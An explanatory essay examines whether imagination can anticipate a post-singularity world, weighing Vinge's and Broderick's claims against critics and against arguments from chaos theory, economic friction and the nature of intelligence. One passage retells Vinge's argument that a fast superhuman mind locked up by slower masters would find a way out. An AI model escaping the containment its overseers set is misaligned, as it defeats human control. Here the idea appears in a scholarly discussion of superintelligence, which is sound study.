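# Can imagination anticipate the world after a technological singularity?

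## The claim and where it comes from

The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the phrase "technological singularity" to mean the point at which superhuman intelligence takes over driving technological progress. He also claimed that people on this side of that point can know little about what lies beyond it. Damien Broderick (2001), an Australian novelist and critic, gave one of the bluntest versions of this claim in *Excerpts from The Spike*, writing that "imagination simply fails when change is pushed at a thousand times the customary rate", and that a million times would be worse still. *The Spike* is his popular book about the singularity, which he renamed "the Spike" after the shape of its curve on a graph of progress against time.

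The sentence belongs to his account of a talk that Vinge gave in February 1995 to the San Diego chapter of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. Vinge started with the objection that exponential growth never lasts. He granted that each technology levels off, but thought that computing as a whole advanced through a series of such curves, with a new one taking over as an old one flattened, and that this trend had about three decades left. Matching the human brain would take hardware either a thousand or a million times better than that of 1995, depending on how much of the brain's work happens inside single cells. He urged the audience to think about the period just after that, asking what people who had built a machine as able as a person would build five months later, and what the machine would build. He joked that from outside, it might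 look like glancing west and not remembering a mountain range there.

Broderick puts most of Vinge's remarks in quotation marks, but the sentence about imagination is outside them, so its wording is Broderick's paraphrase. No transcript or recording of the talk seems to be public, so nobody can check how accurate the paraphrase is. Broderick probably did not exaggerate the strength of the claim. In the same year, Vinge told *Wired* magazine that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", in an interview preserved by the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. But Broderick's paraphrase gives the rate of change as the cause, while in the *Wired* interview Vinge gave the cause as machines "smarter than any human" and did not mention a rate.

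The customary rate is the pace of technological and social change that people of a given period are used to. A thousand years of change at that pace would take one year if change were a thousand times faster, and under nine hours if it were a million times faster.

### Von Neumann, Good and the 1993 paper

The main written source for the claim is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper written for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. It builds on two predecessors. In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. That progress seemed to von Neumann to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people know them. Vinge remarks that von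 Neumann apparently still had a great deal of ordinary progress in mind.

The other predecessor is the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The idea that each step would be faster than the last is more Vinge's than Good's. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

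Vinge extended Good's argument about what machines could do into a claim about what people could know, reasoning from evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each solution in the real world. Humans can test solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a mind able to run such tests much faster still would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He called this a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

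Vinge's evidence that anyone had already run into this difficulty came from his own field, science fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to tell specific stories about what technology may bring, and they had once been able to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead. By 1993, Vinge reported, more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future", and felt that it was close. Even interplanetary empires now seemed a subject for beings beyond humanity, as only galactic ones had before.

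Two things in the paper don't quite fit Broderick's version. First, Vinge writes that superhuman intelligence is, for him, the essence of the singularity, and that without it fast progress would only bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". (He calls a mind that merely runs faster weakly superhuman, and one that is better in kind strongly superhuman.) Second, the later pages describe minds on the other side of the wall, which communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He offers these descriptions as reasons to think that the era will be strange, which they are, but they are also predictions about it.

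### The story that nobody could write

Vinge's own experience with the wall began in high school. In his notes to "Bookworm, Run!" in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls wanting, as a senior in 1962, to write about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. He told the plot to his younger sister, who found it dull except for the part about the chimpanzee. So he wrote about the chimpanzee, and John W. Campbell, the influential editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought the story. Vinge planned to follow it with the "important" one, about the first amplified human.

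Vinge never wrote the sequel. He did once try something similar, and Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In some retellings, Campbell rejects the sequel itself, which is not quite Vinge's account. Vinge took a practical lesson from the letter, which was to keep the superman offstage, or show him as a child or in disguise. He also took a theoretical one: a straightforward extrapolation of technology had tipped him "over an abyss", and he concluded that the same would happen to history once greater intelligences existed. He wrote that a bright man like Mark Twain could foresee television, but a dog never could. The note is older than the 1993 paper. *Vinge law*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong, traces the passage to Vinge's 1987 collection, *True Names and Other Dangers*.

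Campbell's rejection letter was about fiction, and a story with a superhuman hero has to supply the hero's thoughts and choices, scene by scene. A forecast needs much less. Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025) calls Campbell's inference silly, since he had himself printed stories about space travel and atomic bombs long before either existed. That objection seems too quick, because rockets and bombs have no thoughts for a writer to imagine. The same essay has a better reply, drawn from the science writer Ed Yong's book on animal senses. Each species perceives the world in its own way, and although people may not be able to imagine being a dog, they can still study what a dog perceives. Describing a mind is different from knowing what it is like to have that mind, and Campbell did not distinguish the two in his letter.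 Broderick (2012) concluded that writers are "rarely silenced" by the problem, since they can at least tell stories about the approach to the singularity.

### What a singularity is

In his conference slides, Vinge (2005), *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explains that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost. Nothing there need be infinite, and Vinge did not mean the word in that sense. The absolute value function, |x|, is an example. To the left of zero, its graph is the straight line y = −x. Somebody who had seen only that side would extend the line and expect the value −1 at x = 1, where the true value is 1. The function equals 0 at x = 0 and its graph has no gap, but the extrapolation fails because the slope jumps there from −1 to 1.

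But the right-hand side of that graph is also a straight line, as simple as the left. A singularity in this sense makes a model fitted to the left side fail on the right, though it gives no reason to think that every other model would fail too. Vinge's description of the singularity in the note about Campbell, "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", fits this reading rather well. In the rest of that sentence he goes further and says that the world will pass beyond human understanding. The mathematics doesn't support that claim, so he needs the analogy with the dog to make it.

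Vinge wavered over how strongly to state the claim. His phrase in 1995 was "completely unknowable". Vinge (1998) restated the claim in *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list. He wrote that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that he liked to speculate about the world that would follow, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. The 2005 slides use the phrase "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". "Less" is much weaker than "completely" and easier to defend, but people remember the strong version, probably because it is better phrased.

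### Several claims under one name

Vinge's 1998 message answered critics gathered by the economist Robin Hanson. According to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion ran for two weeks on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Much of the argument was over whether humans could understand superhuman minds. Some of it was about what the disagreement was, and that part is still useful.

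Broderick, one of the thirteen, passed on three meanings that the Swedish futurist Anders Sandberg had distinguished. In the *transcension*, humans become unknowable and more than human by augmenting themselves or moving their minds into computers. The *inflexion point* is when the S-shaped curve of progress stops steepening and begins to level off. The *prediction horizon*, or wall, is the date after which people today cannot predict or understand much of what happens. Only the horizon is purely about the observer. It would move if the observer learned more, whereas the transcension would happen or fail to happen regardless of who could predict it. Sandberg thought the transcension the most dangerous of these ideas because so many discussions of it end with the remark that nobody can predict anything, much as a believer might end a conversation by invoking the will of God.

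The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the idea differently, into verticality, superintelligence and unpredictability. Verticality means that the curve of progress climbs so steeply that it looks vertical. In a reply quoted by Finney (1998), Vinge accepted the term with a qualification, saying that the speed-up would have "the appearance of 'Verticality'" when compared with the human phase. Superintelligence means that minds far beyond human ones come into existence. Unpredictability is the strong claim that people do not know much about the world after a singularity and *cannot* know much about it. Bostrom thought that Vinge seemed to hold all three. Bostrom himself accepted that the first two might well be true but doubted the third, and he thought it a pity that some people had built it into the definition, where it works as a mental block. He also pointed out that anyone who really believed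 it would have no reason to try to make a singularity go well, because they would have no idea what any present action would lead to.

Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on artificial intelligence, divided thinking about the singularity into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He put Vinge in the second and observed that the strong claims of the three schools tend to contradict one another.

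### What fails, why, and how badly

Broderick's sentence doesn't specify what people would fail to imagine about the future. It could be the outline, meaning general features such as physical limits and the incentives of whoever lives there. It could be the detail, meaning particular inventions, events and customs. Or it could be what living there would be like. An example from Bostrom separates the three. Suppose somebody knew that the post-singularity world would contain as much pleasure as possible. They would know the outline, but working out the detail of which arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure might be very hard. Someone who knew both might still have no idea how the pleasure felt. People can also be ignorant of one kind of thing while being confident about another. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* argues that people can expect superintelligent beings to have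 ideas beyond present conception, and expect the changes to be profound, without being able to name any of those ideas.

The sources differ on what would make the future unpredictable. In his sentence, Broderick attributes it to speed, while Vinge emphasizes intelligence. Sandberg's later and longer list, *Models of Singularity* (2011), defines the prediction horizon so that either could cause it. A few paragraphs after his sentence on speed, Broderick also points to novelty when he asks how anyone could guess what a physicist or engineer will cook up in her lab ten years from now, let alone forty. That argument requires neither fast change nor clever machines. If speed is the cause, a transition spread over many decades ought to be foreseeable, but if intelligence is the cause, a slow arrival would not help much. If novelty is the cause, the future has always been unpredictable in this way,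 and a singularity only brings the unpredictable part closer.

Last, failures of foresight differ in whether anybody could do something about them. Some are limits in principle, which no effort, training or tool available beforehand could remove. Many household smoke detectors contain a speck of radioactive americium, and according to standard physics no study of it, however thorough, will reveal which atom is going to decay next. Others are limits of capacity, which come from what unaided human minds can hold, and which tools or groups can push back. Few people can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, and nearly anyone can do it with a pencil. The remainder are failures of effort, where people do not try, or give up early, or use poor methods, like the man who is surprised every December by what Christmas costs. (Arthur C. Clarke's older distinction between failures of nerve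 and failures of imagination covers some of the same ground.)

"Simply fails" sounds like a limit in principle, but "customary" suggests a limit that depends on what people are used to, which can change. Vinge's own practice does not settle the question. In slides for a talk to computer professionals, Vinge (2005, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*) advised them to distrust any single grand projection, work out several credible scenarios and watch for symptoms of each, though he admitted that no set of scenarios covers every surprise. Five years later, Vinge (2010) stood by his dates of 2005 to 2030 and asked whether people now knew more about what the world would be like, a question that makes little sense if that world is completely unknowable.

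## The argument from speed

Broderick's sentence blames the rate of change and nothing else, so the reasoning behind it ought to hold even in a world with no superhuman minds. He didn't set that reasoning out. A fair reconstruction has three steps:

1. Foresight reaches across a limited amount of change, which at the customary rate takes H years to happen.
2. When change runs k times faster, the same amount happens in H/k years.
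3. So people can see only H/k years ahead.

If H is 20 years, for example, the foresight horizon shrinks to about 7.3 days at a thousand times the customary rate of change, and to about 10.5 minutes at a million times. On these terms, Vinge's question about what clever machines would build five months later looks hopeless, because five months at a thousandfold speed-up would hold about 417 years of customary change. Galileo first turned a telescope on the sky 417 years ago, in 1609, and any forecast he made then for 2026 would have been of little use.

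The arithmetic is right, and it matters to anyone planning for a particular date, but it doesn't establish Broderick's conclusion. If we could imagine twenty years of change at the customary rate, we can still imagine the same change when it takes a week. If a novelist spends January describing the world after two more decades of ordinary progress, then learns in February that all of it will arrive within a week, she has to change the dates. She may also have to change the characters, who won't have had time to grow old, but she has no reason to discard the inventions. Broderick would also need the premise that a stage of development gets harder to imagine the sooner it comes, and speed alone doesn't support that.

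MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a large and dangerous acceleration, but in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* they also accept that if every process in history sped up equally, the same events would happen, only sooner.

### Twelve bounces

Physicists who study chaos have a formula for how long a forecast lasts, and it makes a good test of this reply. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's first measurement is off by a small amount δ, the error after a time t is roughly δe^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the largest that the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time T at which that happens gives

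T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a long review of the subject, call T the predictability time. If the whole system runs k times faster, errors also grow k times faster, so λ becomes kλ and T falls to T/k. That is the shrinking horizon of step 3. But the product λT, which measures how much error growth a forecast can survive, equals ln(Δ/δ), and k doesn't appear there at all.

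In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) reduces the machine to three round discs on a flat, frictionless table. Each disc has a radius of 2 centimetres and is at least 5 centimetres from the next, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing among them. Two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart hit a disc at slightly different points on its curved edge, so they bounce off at different angles. For a disc of radius R, the angle between their new paths is at least 2d/R. After crossing the gap L to the next disc, the balls are at least 2Ld/R apart. With R = 2 and L = 5, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by at least five.

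Suppose the ball's starting position is uncertain by a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disc, so if two balls started an atom's width apart, one could hit a disc dead centre while the other missed it. Knowing the starting position more precisely would not help, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle the velocity would then be less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however great, could predict more than 12 bounces, even in principle.

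If the table ran a thousand times faster, the prediction would still end after 12 bounces, because the ball's path depends on the geometry of the discs and not on its speed. If those bounces used to take 12 seconds, they would now take 12 milliseconds.

Better instruments also extend prediction surprisingly little. A player who can place the ball to within a ten-millionth of a metre loses track of it at the eighth bounce. Placing it a thousand times more precisely, at the atomic limit, delays this until the twelfth. (The exact gain is ln 1000 / ln 5, or about 4.3 bounces.) Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, call these logarithmic returns. They add that forecasters can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system long after they can no longer predict its exact path. Weather simulations become useless after about ten days, but anyone in London can say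 that next July will probably be warmer than next January. In some chaotic systems, however, the statistics themselves drift unpredictably.

Nobody has measured a Lyapunov exponent for the history of technology, and a new invention differs from a small error about an old one. So we can't use the pinball table to estimate how much technological change people can foresee. But it does show that running a process faster doesn't necessarily make its next stages less predictable.

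### Time to look again

Good pinball players keep the ball in play for much longer than 12 bounces. According to Heninger, professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that will bring it back, and avoid the chaotic parts of the board. They make a short forecast, then start afresh with a new one, but nobody could work the flippers fast enough to do this if the game ran a thousand times faster.

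A government doesn't need an accurate forecast for 2046 if it can revise its forecast every year. At a thousandfold speed-up, what now takes a year would take under nine hours. The government would have to revise its forecast nearly three times a day to keep up, and a parliament would have about a day and a half to pass the laws it now passes in a four-year term. At a millionfold speed-up, what now takes a year would take 32 seconds.

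MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the loss with only a tenfold speed-up, imagining all the developments of 1925 to 2025 packed into the decade after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts around seven months. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. At Broderick's thousandfold rate, the crisis would last 19 minutes.

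Human thought wouldn't speed up along with technology, so MacAskill and Moorhouse offer another version in which the century still lasts a hundred years, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They could still read and understand a description of nuclear weapons, but they would have very little time to check whether it was coming true or to do anything about it.

Whether there is enough time depends on how fast the observer thinks. To a mind that ran a thousand times faster than ours, which Vinge calls weak superhumanity, a world changing a thousand times faster would seem to move at its usual pace. The shortage of time is therefore a limit of the observer's capacity, and fast tools could partly make up for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI advisers might help significantly, but that the speed of human brains and the fixed timetables of institutions would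 still slow decisions.

### How large a speed-up?

Broderick's two figures, a thousand and a million, match the two factors by which Vinge thought computer hardware would have to improve to equal the brain. Those factors measure computing power, and the pace of social change would not necessarily rise by as much. Published estimates of how much progress would speed up tend to be closer to a factor of ten.

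MacAskill and Moorhouse give the most detailed argument. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that once AI research effort had caught up with human effort, more chips and more efficient software would make it grow at least 25-fold a year on current trends. Their model accounts for the tendency of easy discoveries to be made first and for researchers partly hindering one another when they work at the same time. Even so, they calculate that a 600-fold rise in total research effort over ten years would bring a century of progress in a decade. In their cautious scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold and brings somewhat more than three hundred years of progress. Nearly 17,000 times as much effort therefore yields about three times as much progress. They think even greater acceleration is possible, but these numbers give little reason to expect a thousandfold acceleration.

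Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a similar figure in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he suggested that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Even Hanson, who was arguing against Vinge, came close to it in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), an exchange on the Extropians list. He assumed for the sake of argument that growth depends on total computing power, and calculated that the economy would double about every two years. An economy that grows at 4 per cent a year doubles in about 18 years, so Hanson's would double about nine times as fast. The agreement isn't strong evidence, since all three estimates depend on the continued growth of computing. But if they are roughly right, a horizon of 20 years shrinks to about two, which would make planning much harder but is still far longer than 10.5 minutes.

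Hanson doubted that Vinge had shown even this much. His main objection was that a one-off gain in thinking speed makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once but does not in itself make it grow faster afterwards. If better machines doubled the output of an economy growing at 3 per cent a year, the economy would gain about 23 years of growth at once and then continue growing at 3 per cent. A forecaster with a 20-year horizon could not foresee the economy just after the jump, but could then forecast 20 years ahead again, because only a lasting increase in the growth rate shortens the horizon permanently.

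Two historical facts supported him. Progress sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and it hardly sped up in the twentieth century despite enormous gains in processor speed. Hal Finney, a programmer and a regular on the list, replied that computers might have to pass some threshold before they made a difference, and that the world probably still had too little computing power in 1998. His answer is reasonable but hard to test until computers reach any such threshold.

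Yudkowsky had sketched a far sharper acceleration, in which machines as able as people take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster hardware, they make the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months, and the time keeps halving until speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time computers took to double in speed. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the story as an illustration of feedback, not as a forecast.

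In an extreme case, the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. An observer who can foresee only ten doublings sees all but the last day and a half of that time, yet she misses the infinitely many doublings that happen in that day and a half. Measured by amount of change, she sees exactly as far as she would if every doubling took two years.

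### Friction

Several of Vinge's critics thought the world would slow the machines down. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote in 1998 that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". A resistive term is a part of an equation that works like friction, and adding one can keep a solution finite. Benford had in mind glitches, power failures, and the envy of everyone left behind. The philosopher Max More's argument was more economic. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because however fast a machine thought, it would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations.

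Amodei's essay gives a longer list of such obstacles: cells and animals grow at their own pace, some questions need data that nobody has collected, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits limit what people will allow. He thought that intelligence would eventually overcome many of these, but never the laws of physics. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, emphasise how slowly people adopt inventions. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but still count as normal technologies. Factories had electric power for decades before it did much for their productivity, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned their buildings and work around it.

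Such friction could sharply limit the overall gain in speed. Suppose a share s of the work behind each advance can't speed up at all, while the rest runs k times faster. If the steps have to follow one another, the whole runs only 1/(s + (1 − s)/k) times faster, a result computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. Even if s is just 1 per cent, the whole runs less than 100 times faster however large k is, which makes a great difference at the speeds Broderick had in mind.

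| Speed-up of everything that can accelerate | Horizon if all the work accelerates | Horizon if 1% of the work does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 years | 2.2 years |
| 1,000 | 7.3 days | 80 days |
| 1,000,000 | 10.5 minutes | 73 days |

Increasing the speed-up from a thousandfold to a millionfold now shortens the process by only a week. The whole process can't become more than a hundred times faster, no matter how much the other 99 per cent is sped up.

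MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the need for experiments and equipment would slow research, but they make three replies. First, overall progress is an average over many fields, so the slowest field doesn't determine the overall rate. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly while particle physics waited for its next collider. Second, thinking can partly make up for scarce experiments. If laboratory time were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the best possible experiments and learning as much as possible from the results. Third, AI researchers could do things that no human can, such as training for the equivalent of a million years in a branch of mathematics that is only five years old. To be safe, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that friction raises the required research effort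 to 10,000 times today's, which is still far below the ten-million-fold increase in their cautious scenario.

That safety margin is a guess, and it helps only if extra thinking can replace the slow steps. If a drug trial has to run for three years because side effects take that long to appear, ten thousand times more thought won't shorten it. Much therefore depends on whether all progress has to wait for the slow steps, as Amdahl's law assumes, or only some of it. Drugs need trials but proofs in pure mathematics don't, which suggests that different fields would speed up by very different amounts, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

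### Do the slow parts stay foreseeable?

An uneven speed-up weakens the earlier reply to Broderick, which relied on the next stages staying the same and only arriving sooner. If some things speed up and others don't, the stages themselves change. In the compressed century, the atomic bomb arrives in early 1927. If technology alone had sped up, Calvin Coolidge would have decided whether to use it. Assuming physicists could have built it without radar or a second world war, he would have decided in a world that had known neither. Someone who had correctly imagined the world of 1945 could still have got this one badly wrong, because nobody has lived through that combination.

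However, the forecaster would know half of that combination very well, because it would be the world she already lives in. Even at a thousandfold speed-up, nearly everyone alive next week would be alive today, most would live in the same houses, and a pregnancy would still take nine months.

Boffetta and colleagues study a simplified version of this situation, in which a fast, chaotic system gives a slow, regular one small pushes of strength ε. Applied to the two together, the formula for T gives a short predictability time however weak the pushes are. That can't be right for the slow part, since astronomers can still predict the planets when a small asteroid on a chaotic orbit tugs on them. The error about the chaotic part soon reaches its maximum size, and from then on it acts on the slow part like random noise, whose effects add up slowly. The predictability time of the slow part is proportional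 to 1/ε², so pushes ten times weaker leave it predictable for a hundred times longer. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* generalises the formula for T to large errors. Large errors usually grow more slowly than small ones, so a forecast generally lasts longer than the simple formula implies. Boffetta and colleagues give the weather as a familiar case. Small-scale air currents become unpredictable very quickly, but forecasts of large weather systems hold up for about ten days.

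By analogy, something is foreseeable only if it changes slowly and is fairly well insulated from whatever changes fast. The Earth's orbit meets both conditions, and so does the need for sleep, until somebody changes human biology. Wages, laws and alliances don't, because new technology strongly affects them. A forecaster can be sure that the United States will hold a presidential election in November 2028 but have no idea what the candidates will be arguing about.

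Finney expected uneven acceleration to strain society. Laboratories would produce new ideas far faster than people could absorb them, and some people would rush ahead while others held back, which he called "social shear". Hanson replied that this was nothing new, since there had always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice. He was right about the past, but a gap that people can tolerate when change is slow may be much harder to tolerate when it grows ten times faster.

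### Living through it

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the takeoff had already begun and that it felt surprisingly ordinary. He pointed out that an exponential curve looks vertical to someone looking ahead and flat to someone looking back. He asked readers to compare how the AI of 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how those five years had actually felt, and argued that people quickly get used to marvels and soon expect them.

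His point about the curve is sound. If something grows at a steady percentage, it multiplies by the same amount every ten years, so no point on the curve is proportionally steeper than any other. Someone who feels that a wall is just ahead will feel the same ten years later. Michael Lorrey had made a similar argument in the 1998 exchange, describing the singularity as the horizon of each person's vision, which recedes as they approach it. Neither argument covers an intelligence explosion, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

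Altman's comparison also partly supports Broderick. If the AI of 2025 would have sounded incredible in 2020, then most people in 2020 failed to imagine it, even if they later took it calmly. Altman is describing what it is like to live through change, and people can live comfortably in a future they could never have described. He also sells the technology, so he has an interest in calling its arrival gentle. Moreover, people would not adapt any faster if technological change sped up. Chatbots became ordinary within five years, but at a thousandfold speed-up the same amount of change would take less than two days.

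Vinge took up the idea of a horizon three days later, in the same exchange between Finney and colleagues. He agreed that "horizon" was the better word for anyone who became more than human along the way, since such a person might cope with the change easily. He preferred "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or perhaps a goldfish, and a human being. Slowing human affairs down would not help a goldfish understand them.

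## The argument from greater intelligence

Vinge based his case on strongly superhuman minds, which are better in kind, and gave less weight to weakly superhuman ones, which only run faster. He drew the distinction in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), another version of his symposium paper, while discussing whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Given a few years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely find a way out. Five years for the prisoners would be less than three minutes for their masters.

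Such a mind would still have human limits. Vinge guessed that it would "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". A single week at that speed holds about 19,000 years of thinking, and he expected any mind of fixed capacity to repeat itself like a loop of tape after a few thousand years. He suggested that a dog's mind, sped up enough, could get through a thousand years of "doggy living", but he plainly thought it would never reach a human kind of insight. In one of the posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged in 1998, he likewise said that an upload, a human mind copied into a computer, would look superhuman from outside if it only ran faster, but would not become much greater within itself.

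Max More doubted that human-level machines would quickly lead to minds of a better kind. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to increase it. If he was right, the first superhuman minds might surpass ours only in speed for decades or even centuries, and Vinge's argument would not apply to them.

The dog example also leaves open whether people lack something. Dogs evidently lack something that people have, but a thousand years of human living produced calculus, the germ theory of disease and much else without a better brain. Vinge has to show that people lack something too, and he relied on the goldfish example for that.

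### Mark Twain and the goldfish

More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* quotes Vinge's 1997 version of the story. If you brought Mark Twain forward to that year in a time machine, you could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, and he would probably love it. A goldfish given the same explanations would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge thought that someone could explain the progress made so far to Twain, but that after a singularity we would be in the goldfish's position.

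He never set the argument out in steps, but it seems to go like this. After a singularity, minds qualitatively better than ours decide what happens. We can't think their thoughts, any more than a goldfish can think ours. To foresee what an agent will do, you have to be able to follow its thinking. So we can't foresee what those minds will do, and since they will largely shape the world, we can't foresee what it will be like.

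Critics have attacked nearly every part of this. The story itself also has a problem, because it doesn't test foresight. Twain understands 1997 because somebody explains it to him. If he had tried to predict it in the 1880s, he would have done about as badly as everyone else. Being able to understand a world is therefore not enough to foresee it. It may not be necessary either, and some of the best replies to Vinge depend on that.

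### Is there another step up?

In *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) argued that people crossed a sharp divide when they evolved general language, so minds don't lie on a single scale where each creature is baffled by those a little above it. Theories of logic and computation similarly separate systems that can express a wide range of claims from systems that can express only a few, and a goldfish belongs to the second group. It fails to understand people because it can't think abstractly at all, so its failure is no evidence about creatures that can. When a subject is too much for one person, a group can often manage, since groups already run systems that no member fully understands. Hanson also noted that researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. If a superintelligence were as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, he wrote,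 that would suggest "a terrible failing of our sciences of mind".

Sciences do sometimes fail, so the last remark doesn't prove much. Hanson also claimed that even very stupid computer programs could understand almost anything that people explained in enough detail, which stretches the meaning of "understand". But his main point is hard to answer. Vinge's argument requires a second divide, somewhere above people, as deep as the one between people and fish, and facts about goldfish can't show that it exists.

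Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejects the idea of intelligence as a ladder too. On his site, The Technium, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. But he also argues that human minds are not general-purpose, and Hanson's argument requires them to be at least close to that. If human thinking is one specialised kind among many, people may well be unable to grasp other kinds.

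Damien Sullivan, another of Vinge's commentators, gave the divide a basis in mathematics. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. People seem able to imitate one, at least with a good supply of paper. If a superhuman mind is also a computation, then people can in principle follow it. A wristwatch and a computer differ in kind, Sullivan wrote, but a Pentium differs from the much older 8086 processor only in power, and he saw no reason to expect another difference of the first sort above us. (The physicist David Deutsch makes a related claim, that people are "universal explainers".)

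A prediction that is possible in principle may take far too long in practice. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an encyclopedia entry about predicting smarter agents, suggested that anyone could predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, by working through its program by hand. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second. A person checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work, and about 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes. They would then know the move, but not necessarily why it was good, because a person can carry out every step of a calculation without understanding it.

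Sullivan accepted that some ideas might have more parts than a human memory can hold, and that beings who thought a thousand times faster might overwhelm us. So he gives a reason to think that the limit is one of capacity. In the case of Deep Blue, the unaided human falls short by a factor of 200 million.

In *Why do people think humans are stupid*, a LessWrong discussion, DragonGod asked whether an AI could have a thought that no human would understand even in a billion years. One person replied that he had no idea and couldn't think of any practical purpose for which the answer mattered. Another gave the example of a medieval lord facing someone who can make gunpowder. The lord could learn the chemistry if he had a teacher and a winter to study, but that would not help him much when gunpowder brings down his wall.

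Sullivan's second argument is less abstract. In the exchange between Finney and colleagues, he observed that people already live among things that no single person fully understands, such as a Boeing 747. The head of a large company has only a human mind, but her decisions rest on far more processing than any human mind could do. In that sense, he thought, superhuman beings had arrived some time ago. Analysts make a living forecasting what such companies will do, with mixed results, and nobody calls the companies unknowable.

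### Predicting without understanding

Finney took the comparison with insects literally and concluded that we might predict some simple things about posthumans while having no idea of their mental lives. A butterfly presumably understands nothing, but its instincts amount to a rough model of the world, in which a person is a large animal that may be dangerous. The model is right to the extent that people do sometimes try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have done even better, living off people throughout history without any notion of what people are thinking.

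Classics of Science Fiction made a similar case for dogs in 2025. A dog may not comprehend reading, but it understands a lot about people in its own way and might even notice things about them that they don't know themselves. A dog that hears its lead come off the hook can also predict that it is about to go for a walk.

Both replies, however, rely on long acquaintance. Dogs have lived with people for well over ten thousand years, whereas nobody has any experience with posthumans. Finney also chose insects that survived. The Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived on San Francisco's sand dunes, presumably avoided large animals as well as most butterflies do. Those instincts would have helped it escape people with nets, but they didn't protect it when the city built over the dunes, and the last sightings date from the early 1940s. We might likewise be good at predicting only the parts of posthuman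 behaviour that matter least to us.

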